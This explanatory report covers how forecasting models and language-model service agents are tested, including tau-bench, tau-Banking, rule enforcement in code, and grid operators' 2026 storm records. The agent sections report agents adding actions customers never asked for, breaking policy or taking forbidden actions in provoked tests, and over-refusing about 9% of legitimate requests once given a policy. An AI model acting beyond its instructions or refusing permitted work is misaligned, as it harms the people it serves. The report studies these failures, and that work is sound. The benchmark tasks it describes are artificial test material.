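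Researchers have also built the physics of the grid into the training of neural networks. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, report smaller worst-case violations than with ordinary neural networks. They studied the DC version of the problem, which simplifies power flow to linear equations. Some violations remain, so the operator needs a further step to deal with them.

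That step can be written code that repairs the network's answer, an example of the hard limits described in the previous section. The code looks for the nearest dispatch that meets every limit. For an answer of 606 and 392, it minimises

(a − 606)² + (b − 392)², subject to a + b = 1,000 and 0 ≤ a ≤ 600

and finds 600 and 400, which is also the cheapest dispatch. Repair doesn't always restore the lowest cost. If the network returns 560 and 430, the nearest valid answer is 565 and 435, which costs $1,050 an hour more than necessary.

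Another option is to give the network's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point, so the solver still enforces the limits. Either method uses up some of the time the network saved. On a real grid, where voltages matter as well as power, finding the nearest valid dispatch can be almost as hard as solving the original problem. A fair test would therefore compare total time and cost after repair, including on days when the grid is most stressed.

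### Credit data and slow feedback

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) observed that tests for distribution shift were well established for image and language models but scarce for tabular data (data in rows and columns), even though credit scoring and medical diagnosis rely on such data. TableShift was an attempt to fill that gap. The 2026 tests by Lawal and colleagues, described in the previous section, used engineering data, so their results may not carry over to loans.

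The choice of error measure matters in credit because accuracy can make a large rise in defaults look small. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who its model predicts will repay, and 4% of them default in a normal year but 8% in a recession. Defaults have doubled, yet the model's accuracy on approved loans has fallen only from 96% to 92%. A useful test would report the predicted and actual default rates and the resulting losses.

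The success of adaptive load forecasting is a poor guide for lenders, because demand figures arrive within a day or two and loan outcomes take much longer. If a model halves a lasting error each time it learns an outcome, four outcomes remove about 94% of it. That takes about a week for daily load forecasts. A model that predicts default within a year needs at least four years to learn the outcomes of four successive groups of loans, unless the lender can use early missed payments instead. By then the recession may be over, and the correction could be wrong in the other direction, as the Italian adjustment was in France.

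### When several operators use AI

Most of these experiments test one model at a time, but RAND, a US research organisation, has studied what happens as AI use spreads across a grid. It first modelled a very cold week in Europe. In the simulation, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

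For a later working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations in which they gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The grid performed well at first, but began to perform worse once a critical mass of operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand the unexpected actions and to respond as the grid's performance fluctuated.

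The problem in these simulations came from the mixture of operators, so testing each operator's AI separately might not have revealed it. This differs from a common-cause failure, because here every component could be working as designed. The result depends on how the researchers modelled the operators without AI. Real control rooms can call their neighbours and agree on limits for unusual actions, which might delay or prevent the decline.

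### Differences between a replay and live operation

Nobody acts on a forecast made in a replay of historical data, so French demand in the lockdown experiment was the same whichever model was forecasting it. In live operation, a low forecast can leave the grid short of power, raise prices and lead large customers to cut their use, which changes the demand the model has to predict next. The effect is stronger in lending, where the model's decisions determine which loans are made.

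Researchers studying a past disruption also know how demand changed. Obst and colleagues could choose methods suited to a sudden, lasting fall in demand, whereas an engineer on the first day of a disruption has to decide whether a large error reflects a change in the pattern of demand, a faulty meter or one unusual day. Live contests remove some of this advantage and expose ordinary mistakes. De Vilmarest and Goude discovered that a bug had affected two of the models in their winning entry during the first week, and that combining several models had hidden its effect.

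These studies also cover few separate events. The 2020 heat records include many neighbouring grid points in the same heat wave, and the lockdown studies cover different places in a single pandemic. A utility can make its own replays harder by delaying the data feeds, using the weather forecasts available at the time and hiding the date of the disruption from the team running the model.

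## Experiments on language-model agents that must follow fixed rules

A refund agent's work is harder to score than a load forecast, because one request can lead to many different conversations and the agent can reply fluently while making a wrong payment. Researchers therefore have agents serve simulated customers, then check how the agents changed the company's records.

### Simulated customers and a check of the database

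Many of these tests descend from τ-bench (tau-bench), which came from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, invented a shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations, and wrote 115 tasks for the first and 50 for the second. A trial works like this:

1. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she wants whichever saves more money.
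2. The agent has the company's policy in its prompt. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, and only after delivery.
3. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools that read or change the database. The tools' code enforces some rules, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many free bags each class of member gets, appear only in the written policy, so the agent can break them.
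4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed, such as the amount saved.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The wording of the conversation doesn't matter, so the program needs no human judge. But an agent can break policy and still pass. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes the correct return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

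Of 36 failed conversations by GPT-4o, then the best model on the test, 55% involved the agent entering a wrong detail or giving the customer wrong information. In one, the customer wanted a dimmer lamp with a mains adapter, and the agent picked the wrong lamp from the catalogue. In another 25% the agent made the wrong decision, such as exchanging one item when the customer wanted to exchange two, which used up the one exchange allowed per order. In 19% it completed only part of the request. Checks written in code would catch few errors of the first kind, because an exchange for the wrong lamp is still a valid exchange.

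Removing the policy from the prompt cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33% to 11% in the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% in the retail tasks. Most of its success in the retail tasks therefore came from common sense rather than from reading the rules. A good score on ordinary rules may not carry over to a retailer with unusual ones.

### Average success and repeated success

Average success doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

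C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. With three successes in four trials, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

Two agents can have the same average and very different values of pass^8:

| Pattern of failures | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |
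| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and one never does | 90% | 0.90 |

At a desk that handles 10,000 requests a day, both agents would fail about 1,000 times, but they need different fallbacks. If the failures are concentrated in one kind of request that the agent always gets wrong, the retailer can identify that kind by testing and send all such requests to staff or to the old form. This would remove every failure, but staff or the form would have to handle a tenth of the requests.

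If the failures are spread evenly, no kind of request fails more often than the others, so the retailer has to check individual actions. It could run the agent twice on each request, without letting either run change the database, and act only if the two proposals match. If the runs fail independently, both are wrong 1% of the time, and about 18% of requests go to staff because one run was right and the other wrong. This check does not catch concentrated failures if the agent makes the same mistake each time, because the two wrong proposals would match.

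In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. Its average chance of succeeding on the same shop task in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) was just under 25%. This would have been about 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, so the agent handled some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever.

### Results for the models of 2026

Those scores are now out of date. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline and shop tasks, and of the telecom tasks added in a 2025 successor, τ²-bench. Kang and colleagues explain that in the telecom tasks the customer also has to carry out some steps, because the agent has no tool for them.

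Sierra released a harder test, τ-Banking, in March 2026. The agent works for a fictional bank whose rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, the customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find the policies for both requests, notice that they interact, handle the requests in the right order and later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy. Any mistake in these steps leaves the database in the wrong state. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that a program grades 96 of the 97 tasks without help from a language model.

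Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* reports newer scores on the same tasks from an independent testing company.

| Tester and date | Best model | Average success | All four attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The next two models on the December list scored 50.7% and 50.5%, and the gap between first and third is less than one task in 97. Part of the rise since Sierra's tests may come from better grading. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a version of the test that corrected errors in the scoring of agents that recovered from a setback. The company also dropped the test from its main index in September, so it may not have run all the newest models.

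Even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents directly, the best result in March was only about 40%, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Many models carried out the correct actions but then added one the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

The replacement in the index is AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 unpublished tasks across simulated business software, developed with the automation company Zapier. The tasks span areas including finance, staffing, sales and customer support, and breaking a single business rule reduces a task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 68.5% with partial credit, but the model completed only 41.6% of tasks in full without breaking a rule, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 32.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4% for the company's own run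 of AutomationBench. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which includes newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra leads on staffing tasks with 43.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon leads on finance tasks with 65%.

A model's ability to follow rules is partly separate from its ability to complete tasks. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that every model it tested broke rules, averaging from 0.46 breaches per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest breaches but not the highest overall score. A retailer that chose a model by overall score could therefore get one that breaks more rules than a lower-scoring model would.

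Results also depend on who builds the agent around the model. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave AI developers a business's records, existing code and a client to question, and had them build a complete service agent. Agents built by the best AI developer, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while agents built by human experts passed 82.2%. A model's published score is therefore little guide to how a new service desk will perform without tests of that desk's own prompts, tools and policy documents.

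### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and office tasks. They ran each task five times and measured how consistent the outcomes were:

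consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. With enough runs, the first agent in the pass^8 table would score 0.64 and the second would score 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the average success rate.

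Consistency remained low for all the models, including the newest. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. The order matters to a bank that must show an auditor that the agent checked a customer's identity before it moved money. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

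The robustness tests made tools fail with 20% probability, renamed fields, changed date formats, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, although the tests covered only some of the changes that a working system encounters. Rewording the instructions reduced performance more, by an amount that varied widely between models. Ordinary software tends to have the opposite weakness. A refund form with a menu is unaffected by how customers phrase their complaints, but its code may stop working if someone renames a database field.

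Predictability is the most important property for a fallback. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if the tasks it rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and it discriminates well if its successes get higher ratings than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which cases to send to staff. Newer models were clearly better calibrated. Their discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

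The newest models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. For all models, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Written code can prevent many of these errors by calculating the amount itself.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Enough ability must eventually produce consistency, however, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores at least 0.96 on their measure. The finding therefore applies to agents that still fail fairly often, as the best ones do on τ-Banking. The study also used two sets of tasks and one way of building the agent for each, and its models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

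### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models build an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always produce the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, and the outcomes still varied.

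Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, explains why. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

The same request can produce different answers mainly because a server handles requests from many users together, in batches. To keep the chip busy, the software divides its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and everything after that point may differ. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but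 in He's test, repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave results that were identical to the last digit.

In He's experiment, a large Qwen model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

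The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the system. A smaller model needed 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, about 60% longer than with the standard software. Thinking Machines attributes much of the delay to code that was not yet optimised.

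The fix doesn't guarantee the same answer on different equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of graphics chips also change the output. Models that write out long reasoning are especially sensitive because an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. A retailer that rents a model over the internet usually controls neither the batches nor the chips. If it needs to explain a past decision, it should store the request, the answer and the tool calls rather than rely on reproducing them later.

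The fix can also raise pass^8 without reducing failures. If both the agent and the simulated customer gave the same answers every time, pass^8 would equal average success. Real customers would still word the same request differently, and the agent could treat those customers differently.

### Repeatability in financial tasks

Models vary widely in how often they give the same output for the same input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and a small Llama model less than a tenth of the time. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial work. Two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were 100% consistent at temperature zero. Another model was 75% consistent when answering from retrieved documents, and the least consistent model scored 12.5% on all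 tasks at any temperature.

*LLM Output Drift* attributes the worst result to the model's architecture and reports that consistency didn't change with the number of simultaneous requests. This seems to conflict with He's explanation. Both can be right if the servers in the financial tests didn't change how they divided their sums as the load grew, but the published figures don't show whether they did. A bank should therefore test a model on the server and under the load it will actually use, rather than rely on a consistency figure for the model alone.

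Most decisions also do not require identical text across runs. Two differently worded summaries of a loan file do no harm if both lead to the same decision, but changing one word from "approve" to "decline" reverses the decision. A bank could compare the structured actions an agent proposes over repeated runs, much as τ-bench compares the final database instead of the conversation.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

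The simplest way to make an agent follow a policy is to write it in the prompt, but compliance can depend heavily on the wording. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested programming agents on a trivial rule that a few lines of ordinary code could check every time. The agents had to put a certain comment under the first line of every function they added or changed. With the rule written in four styles, Claude Opus 5 complied between 64% and 78% of the time, depending on the style, and Claude Sonnet 5 complied between 17% and 72% of the time.

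Written rules still help a great deal. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to lead to a forbidden action. The model took a forbidden action in 98.5% of cases without the policy and in 14.8% with the policy in its prompt. The policy also made it more cautious, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Having a separately trained language model review each action cut the violation rate to 8.2%. Ordinary customers create such situations less often, so these rates don't predict how often a working service desk would break its rules.

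Written code can rule out the remaining breaches only for rules that software can check, and the number of such rules depends on the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) took the τ²-bench shop, airline and telecom rules that software can enforce when an agent calls a tool, and translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The translation has 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the original policy, so the experiment counts the actions they block separately to avoid treating permitted actions as prevented breaches.

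For a second set of tests, *LEANGUARD* requires a new, single-use confirmation before each sensitive change. This prevents an agent from passing the check without asking the customer, which τ-bench's own check allows.

A fair comparison of ways to enforce rules on an agent must change only the enforcement. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) uses four versions of one agent, with and without data-handling rules in the prompt, and with and without code that enforces the rules on tool calls. If the code prevents as many breaches without the rules in the prompt as with them, the prompt adds nothing to compliance, although it may still keep the agent from wasting steps on actions the code will block. The experiment also compares the code with a reviewer that reads the agent's output.

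Experimenters also need to count completed tasks, because code that blocked every action would prevent every breach but complete nothing. In *PolicyGuard*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse and 26 require it to act, so an agent that always refused could pass 48% of them. The fixed enforcement in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* did well on both breaches and completed tasks.

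Outside checks may prevent fewer bad outcomes as models improve. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful side effects. An automatic review of the model's actions cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The review didn't use fixed rules, so the results aren't direct evidence about rules written in code. They do suggest that an organisation should remeasure the benefit of its checks whenever it changes the model. Code that caps payments costs so little to run that it can be worth keeping even if it rarely blocks anything.

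### Faulty tasks and simulated customers

Errors in a test can make agents look worse than they are. Of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, 24 had wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions, according to Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. On those, average success rose significantly and almost every agent's confidence ratings looked better, because the full set had penalised agents for being sure of correct answers.

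A check of the final database can also be too strict. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes support tasks for an online bank and other businesses in which a correct decision fails the check if the agent records it with a nonstandard value.

Other errors inflate the agents' scores. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records that the university withdrew one set of results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test. *MAD-OPD* (2026) follows the default scoring of τ²-bench, which leaves out conversations that crash, and accepts a run if at least 90% finish normally. A service desk has to count crashes as failures, whatever caused them. An agent that passes 80% of the finished conversations could therefore have served only 72% of its customers.

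Simulated customers are also easier to serve in some ways than real ones. Yao and colleagues gave each task exactly one correct outcome and rewrote the instructions until they were unambiguous. Real customers bring cases that the policy doesn't settle, and a service desk needs its staff most for those cases. Most simulated customers also aren't trying to cheat, and Kang and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, CRAFT, for those who are.

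In other ways, simulated customers are harder for an agent to serve than real ones. In the lamp example, the simulated customer accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features, but a real buyer might have noticed the mistake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave the same 165 τ-bench tasks to people and to simulated customers and measured how their behaviour differed. Because both groups had the same tasks, faulty answer keys can't explain the difference.

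The number of tasks limits what any of these scores can show about rare errors. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 conversations. Even if all 130 succeeded and were independent, the 3/n rule would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. A retailer's own test should use far more conversations, all under its own policy, with some staff playing confused, angry and dishonest customers.

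## Operating records of grid operators and banks

Operating records cover decisions made under real deadlines, with the weather forecasts and staff available that day, so they include errors that a replay of historical data leaves out. They can't show how a different model would have performed, because each event happens only once. Someone may also have changed the model's output before the forecast was published.

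### Load forecasting at three US grid operators

MISO, which balances the grid from Manitoba to Louisiana, has used linear regression for its short-term load forecast and neural networks for its seven-day forecast since 2013. A simple model can forecast demand well a few hours ahead because the latest demand readings contain most of the information it needs.

PJM blends the output of several models using preset weights, and its operators can adjust the result. For example, forecasts of 140,000, 143,000 and 138,000 megawatts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a blend of 140,500 megawatts. If the first model begins to fail, it keeps its 50% weight until somebody changes it, whereas the adaptive mixtures in the French lockdown experiments adjusted their weights automatically.

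*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that models often degrade gradually, so staff struggle to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup. Alarms help only if someone has time to respond. PJM planned to deploy a learned model that forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but it ended the project because volunteers had built the model and there were no dedicated staff to maintain it.

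ERCOT uses learned models for two newer forecasting problems: how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and how much power large flexible loads will draw. These loads are customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their use at short notice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that forecast both quantities two hours, a day and a week ahead, with hourly updates. The main forecast averages seven models: a decision tree, a support vector regression and five ensembles.

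Averaging helps less when models share a weakness. The five ensembles usually consist of decision trees, so six of the seven models probably give nearly flat predictions once conditions go beyond the training data. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a separate forecast from an LSTM, a neural network that processes data in sequence. Adding a different type of model makes sense, but that model isn't necessarily more reliable in a storm. LSTMs are recurrent networks, and in the Texas experiments described earlier, the error of a recurrent network nearly doubled in extreme events.

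### ERCOT's market-price checks

Every few minutes, ERCOT's dispatch program calculates wholesale prices and how much each plant should produce. A wrong input can lead to a wrong price even if the code has no faults. A validation team looks for such prices, and ERCOT found that incorrect input data caused most of the anomalies.

The team's existing tool is a rule-based model. ERCOT describes the process as slow and error-prone, and says some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT doesn't list the rules, but an invented example shows how a fixed rule can miss an error. Suppose someone enters a power line's limit as 60 megawatts instead of 600. The program then runs an expensive plant in the city, and the local price rises from $30 to $55 per megawatt-hour. A rule that flags prices above $1,000 will miss this, because $55 is ordinary on a busy afternoon and strange only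 on a mild night when demand is low.

The replacement, which was still in development in August 2025, examines the program's inputs as well as its prices. Part of it uses standard statistics. A z-score measures how far a price is from the average:

z = (price − average price) / standard deviation

If prices on mild nights average $30 with a standard deviation of $5, a price of $55 has a z-score of 5, which is very unusual. The other statistical method, Grubbs' test, checks whether the most extreme value in a set is too far from the rest to be plausibly due to chance. The tool also uses learned models, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees, an LSTM and transformers. These can learn which prices normally accompany which inputs. ERCOT reports that in early results the tool found anomalies and diagnosed their causes more quickly and efficiently, but it gives no detection or false-alarm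 rates.

A learned checker depends on historical data, which may contain errors or be out of date. If an error went unnoticed for six months, the data contain six months of unlabelled wrong prices, and a model fitted to them may treat those prices as normal. In December 2025 ERCOT also began to optimise energy and reserves together in real time, with a new treatment of batteries, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The same inputs can now produce different prices, so ERCOT would need to refit the tool on data from the new market. The old rules would take little effort to keep as a backup in the meantime.

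PJM had less success with a similar idea. After a trading firm's default caused large losses, PJM built a learned tool to flag unusual bids in the market where the firm had traded. Walter and colleagues report that changes in the market data broke the tool's displays, that nobody was assigned to watch them, and that analysts had no clear way to act on an unusual bid. Knowing what to do is easier at ERCOT, because staff can correct a wrong line limit once they find it.

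### Forecast errors in five winters

The table compares forecasts with demand in three severe storms. The forecasts differ in purpose and in how far ahead the operators made them, so the table doesn't rank the operators. Percentages are shares of actual or estimated demand.

| Operator and date | Forecast, megawatts | Demand, megawatts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, February 2021 | 67,200 (extreme case in its assessment before the winter) | 76,800 (estimate without power cuts) | 9,600 too low (13%) |
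| PJM, 23 December 2022 | 127,000 (before the day) | 134,700 | 7,700 too low (6%) |
| ERCOT, 26 January 2026 | 84,500 (assuming no cutbacks by customers) | 75,600 (implied by ERCOT's later figures) | 8,900 too high (12%) |
| PJM, 27 January 2026 | 147,300 (five days ahead) | At most 140,000 | At least 7,300 too high (5%) |
| PJM, 29 January 2026 | 145,300 (two days ahead) | 140,000 | 5,300 too high (4%) |

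For more than two days in February 2021, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half its record winter peak at the time, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The report is by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Operators in Texas and neighbouring regions cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest such cut in US history. Forecast error was not the main cause of the disaster. A perfect forecast would have given ERCOT more warning, but frozen plants still could not have run.

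The power cuts also make the forecast error impossible to measure directly, because ERCOT recorded how much electricity customers received, not how much they would have used. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, since they cannot observe whether those applicants would have repaid.

In December 2022, unplanned outages across the eastern US and Canada reached 90,500 megawatts, and operators in the Southeast cut 5,400 megawatts of demand, according to POWER's *Five Winters After Uri*. Forecast errors contributed more clearly this time. ScottMadden's *Winter System Performance*, which summarises the joint FERC and NERC inquiry, lists forecasts that fell short of peak demand in the coldest periods as a feature this storm shared with earlier ones. The cold reached PJM on the Friday before Christmas, and any model fitted to PJM's history had few examples of such low temperatures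 combined with holiday patterns of work and travel.

Demand exceeded forecasts again in January 2024, but operators avoided power cuts, according to MRO's *FERC, NERC and Regional Entities Complete Operational Review of System Performance*. In January 2026 the largest errors in Texas and at PJM were overestimates of demand, contrary to what an operator might reasonably have expected after the earlier storms.

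### PJM in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, PJM forecast a record winter peak of 147,300 megawatts for the morning of the 27th. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) explains the forecast as the previous record of about 144,000 megawatts plus roughly 2,000 for growth in demand and 2,000 for colder weather. The effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was forecast to be 2°F lower than on the day of the previous record, but it turned out to be 6°F higher than forecast.

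PJM's estimate implies that demand changes by about 1,000 megawatts per degree Fahrenheit. At that rate, the temperature error accounts for about 6,000 megawatts of the demand forecast error, which was at least 7,300 megawatts. This split is rough because demand doesn't respond equally to every degree, and school and office closures also lowered demand.

PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce most closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., too late for any model to use the announcements in that forecast. The morning peak follows between 7 and 9 a.m. The announcements also come from many places in different formats, and PJM finds it difficult to convert them into a change in demand in megawatts. Forecasters could estimate the chance of closures from the snow forecast, but PJM would need records of past closures to fit such a model.

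The forecasts remained too high after the storm. On 27 January, PJM expected to break its winter record on each of the next three days, according to PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026). Its forecast for the 30th was 148,000 megawatts. Demand peaked at 140,049 megawatts on the 29th, so PJM did not break the record. The forecast for the 30th was at least 7,900 megawatts too high.

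Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, list the four days in January on which PJM's day-ahead forecast for the peak hour was wrong by more than 3%. They give these reasons:

| Day | Direction of error | PJM's explanation | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Too low | Colder than forecast | Weather input |
| 20 January | Too high | Demand lower than expected after a holiday, despite colder weather | Load model or its calendar data |
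| 27 January | Too high | Much warmer than forecast | Weather input, with closures |
| 28 January | Too high | Much warmer than forecast | Weather input |

The largest error was 7.65%, or roughly 10,000 megawatts. Errors in weather forecasts explain most of PJM's worst days that month. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test because PJM did not publish the forecasts its models would have produced with the correct temperatures. An engineer could isolate the effect of the weather forecasts by rerunning each model with recorded temperatures. Any remaining error would come from the load model, the closures or an operator's adjustment.

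For the previous month's cold wave, by contrast, PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists both modelling the first cold event of the season and temperatures below the forecast as difficulties. A model that adapts to its recent errors has only errors from mild weeks to adapt to before the first cold week.

Monthly averages conceal almost all of this. The same PJM engineers' reports for December 2025 and February 2026 complete the winter:

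| Month | Average error, all hours | Average error, peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.78% | 1.57% |
| January 2026 | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| February 2026 | 1.76% | 1.71% |

January had the lowest all-hours error of the three months, although it included the worst forecasts. A utility that judged its model by this average would have seen nothing unusual. All six figures also meet PJM's 3% target.

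The high forecasts affected PJM's operating decisions. Because of the way gas is traded over weekends, PJM had to decide by 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January which gas plants it would run until Tuesday morning. It committed plants in advance, partly because some might not have started in the cold, and held back about 5,000 megawatts of oil-fired plants to save their fuel. It also obtained a federal order under which 39 generating units ran for a combined 1,035 hours beyond their permit limits. PJM took these precautions against fuel shortages and breakdowns as well as high demand, and outages averaged about 24,000 megawatts over the nine days. The forecast error therefore caused only part of the cost.

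PJM's reserves fell below the market requirement during the evening peaks of 23, 30 and 31 January, even with demand below the forecast. If demand had been 7,000 megawatts above the forecast instead of 7,000 below it, PJM would have had to cover the difference with plants it had been unable to start or had been saving.

That difference in consequences affects how a forecast should be judged. Miller (2026) observes in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets* that grid operators often have an incentive to overestimate demand. PJM maintains that its 147,000-megawatt forecast was logical given the expected temperatures, and nothing it has published shows a deliberate margin. But if operators do add a safety margin to a forecast, its error no longer measures the model's accuracy. Adding the margin to the reserve instead, as California does with its chosen percentile, keeps it separate from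 the forecast.

### What lowered demand in Texas

ERCOT gave two explanations for its error in the same storm. Two days after the peak it pointed to extra cloud, which kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to school and business closures. ERCOT (2026) later estimated how much large customers had cut their use:

| Type of customer | Estimated reduction, megawatts |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | 4,200 |
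| Cryptocurrency mining | 4,100 |
| Steel manufacturing | 420 |
| Data centres | 170 |
| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 |

Adding these reductions back gives a peak of 84,558 megawatts, 58 more than the forecast of about 84,500. This suggests that the model predicted almost exactly what demand would have been without them, and that the error came from the assumption that nobody would cut back.

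The match is less convincing than it looks because ERCOT had no estimate for the closures and had already reported milder weather than expected. Both would have lowered demand further. If closures removed another 1,500 megawatts, for example, demand without any cutbacks or closures would have been about 86,000 megawatts, and the forecast would have been too low despite the milder weather. The match may therefore be the result of two errors that cancelled out. ERCOT also had to calculate the estimated reductions, since it can't meter the electricity that a mine would have used.

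The assumption was also a human choice about what to forecast. A forecast that assumes no cutbacks is useful for planning, because an operator shouldn't count on miners to switch off. The operator also needs a forecast of likely demand, to avoid running plants unnecessarily. ERCOT's newer tool forecasts flexible loads such as mines, but ERCOT did not publish the tool's forecasts for the storm alongside these estimates. Those forecasts would have been a good test of whether the learned models can predict cutbacks in conditions that are rare in their data.

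Texas had no systemwide power cuts. In September 2026, the joint review of that winter's storms by FERC and NERC found no significant disruption on the wider US grid either, and credited better preparation, plants committed in advance and emergency federal orders. It still listed better load forecasting among the improvements needed. POWER reports that NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, had told Congress in March that the storm was a near miss. Operators had declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. Robb acknowledged that temperatures above the forecast and widespread closures may have eased the strain, so the forecasting errors may have coincided with good luck for the grid.

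### Value-at-risk and backtesting

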